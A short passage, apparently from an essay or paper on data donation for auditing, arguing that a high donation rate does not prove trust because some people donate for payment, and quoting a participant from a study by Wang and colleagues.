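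A high donation rate isn't proof of trust either, because some people will take the risk for money. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said they would never donate a medical record to a for-profit organisation, but added, "They can BUY it from me for a reasonable amount." An auditor could get many more conversations by paying for them, without increasing anyone's trust in the auditor.
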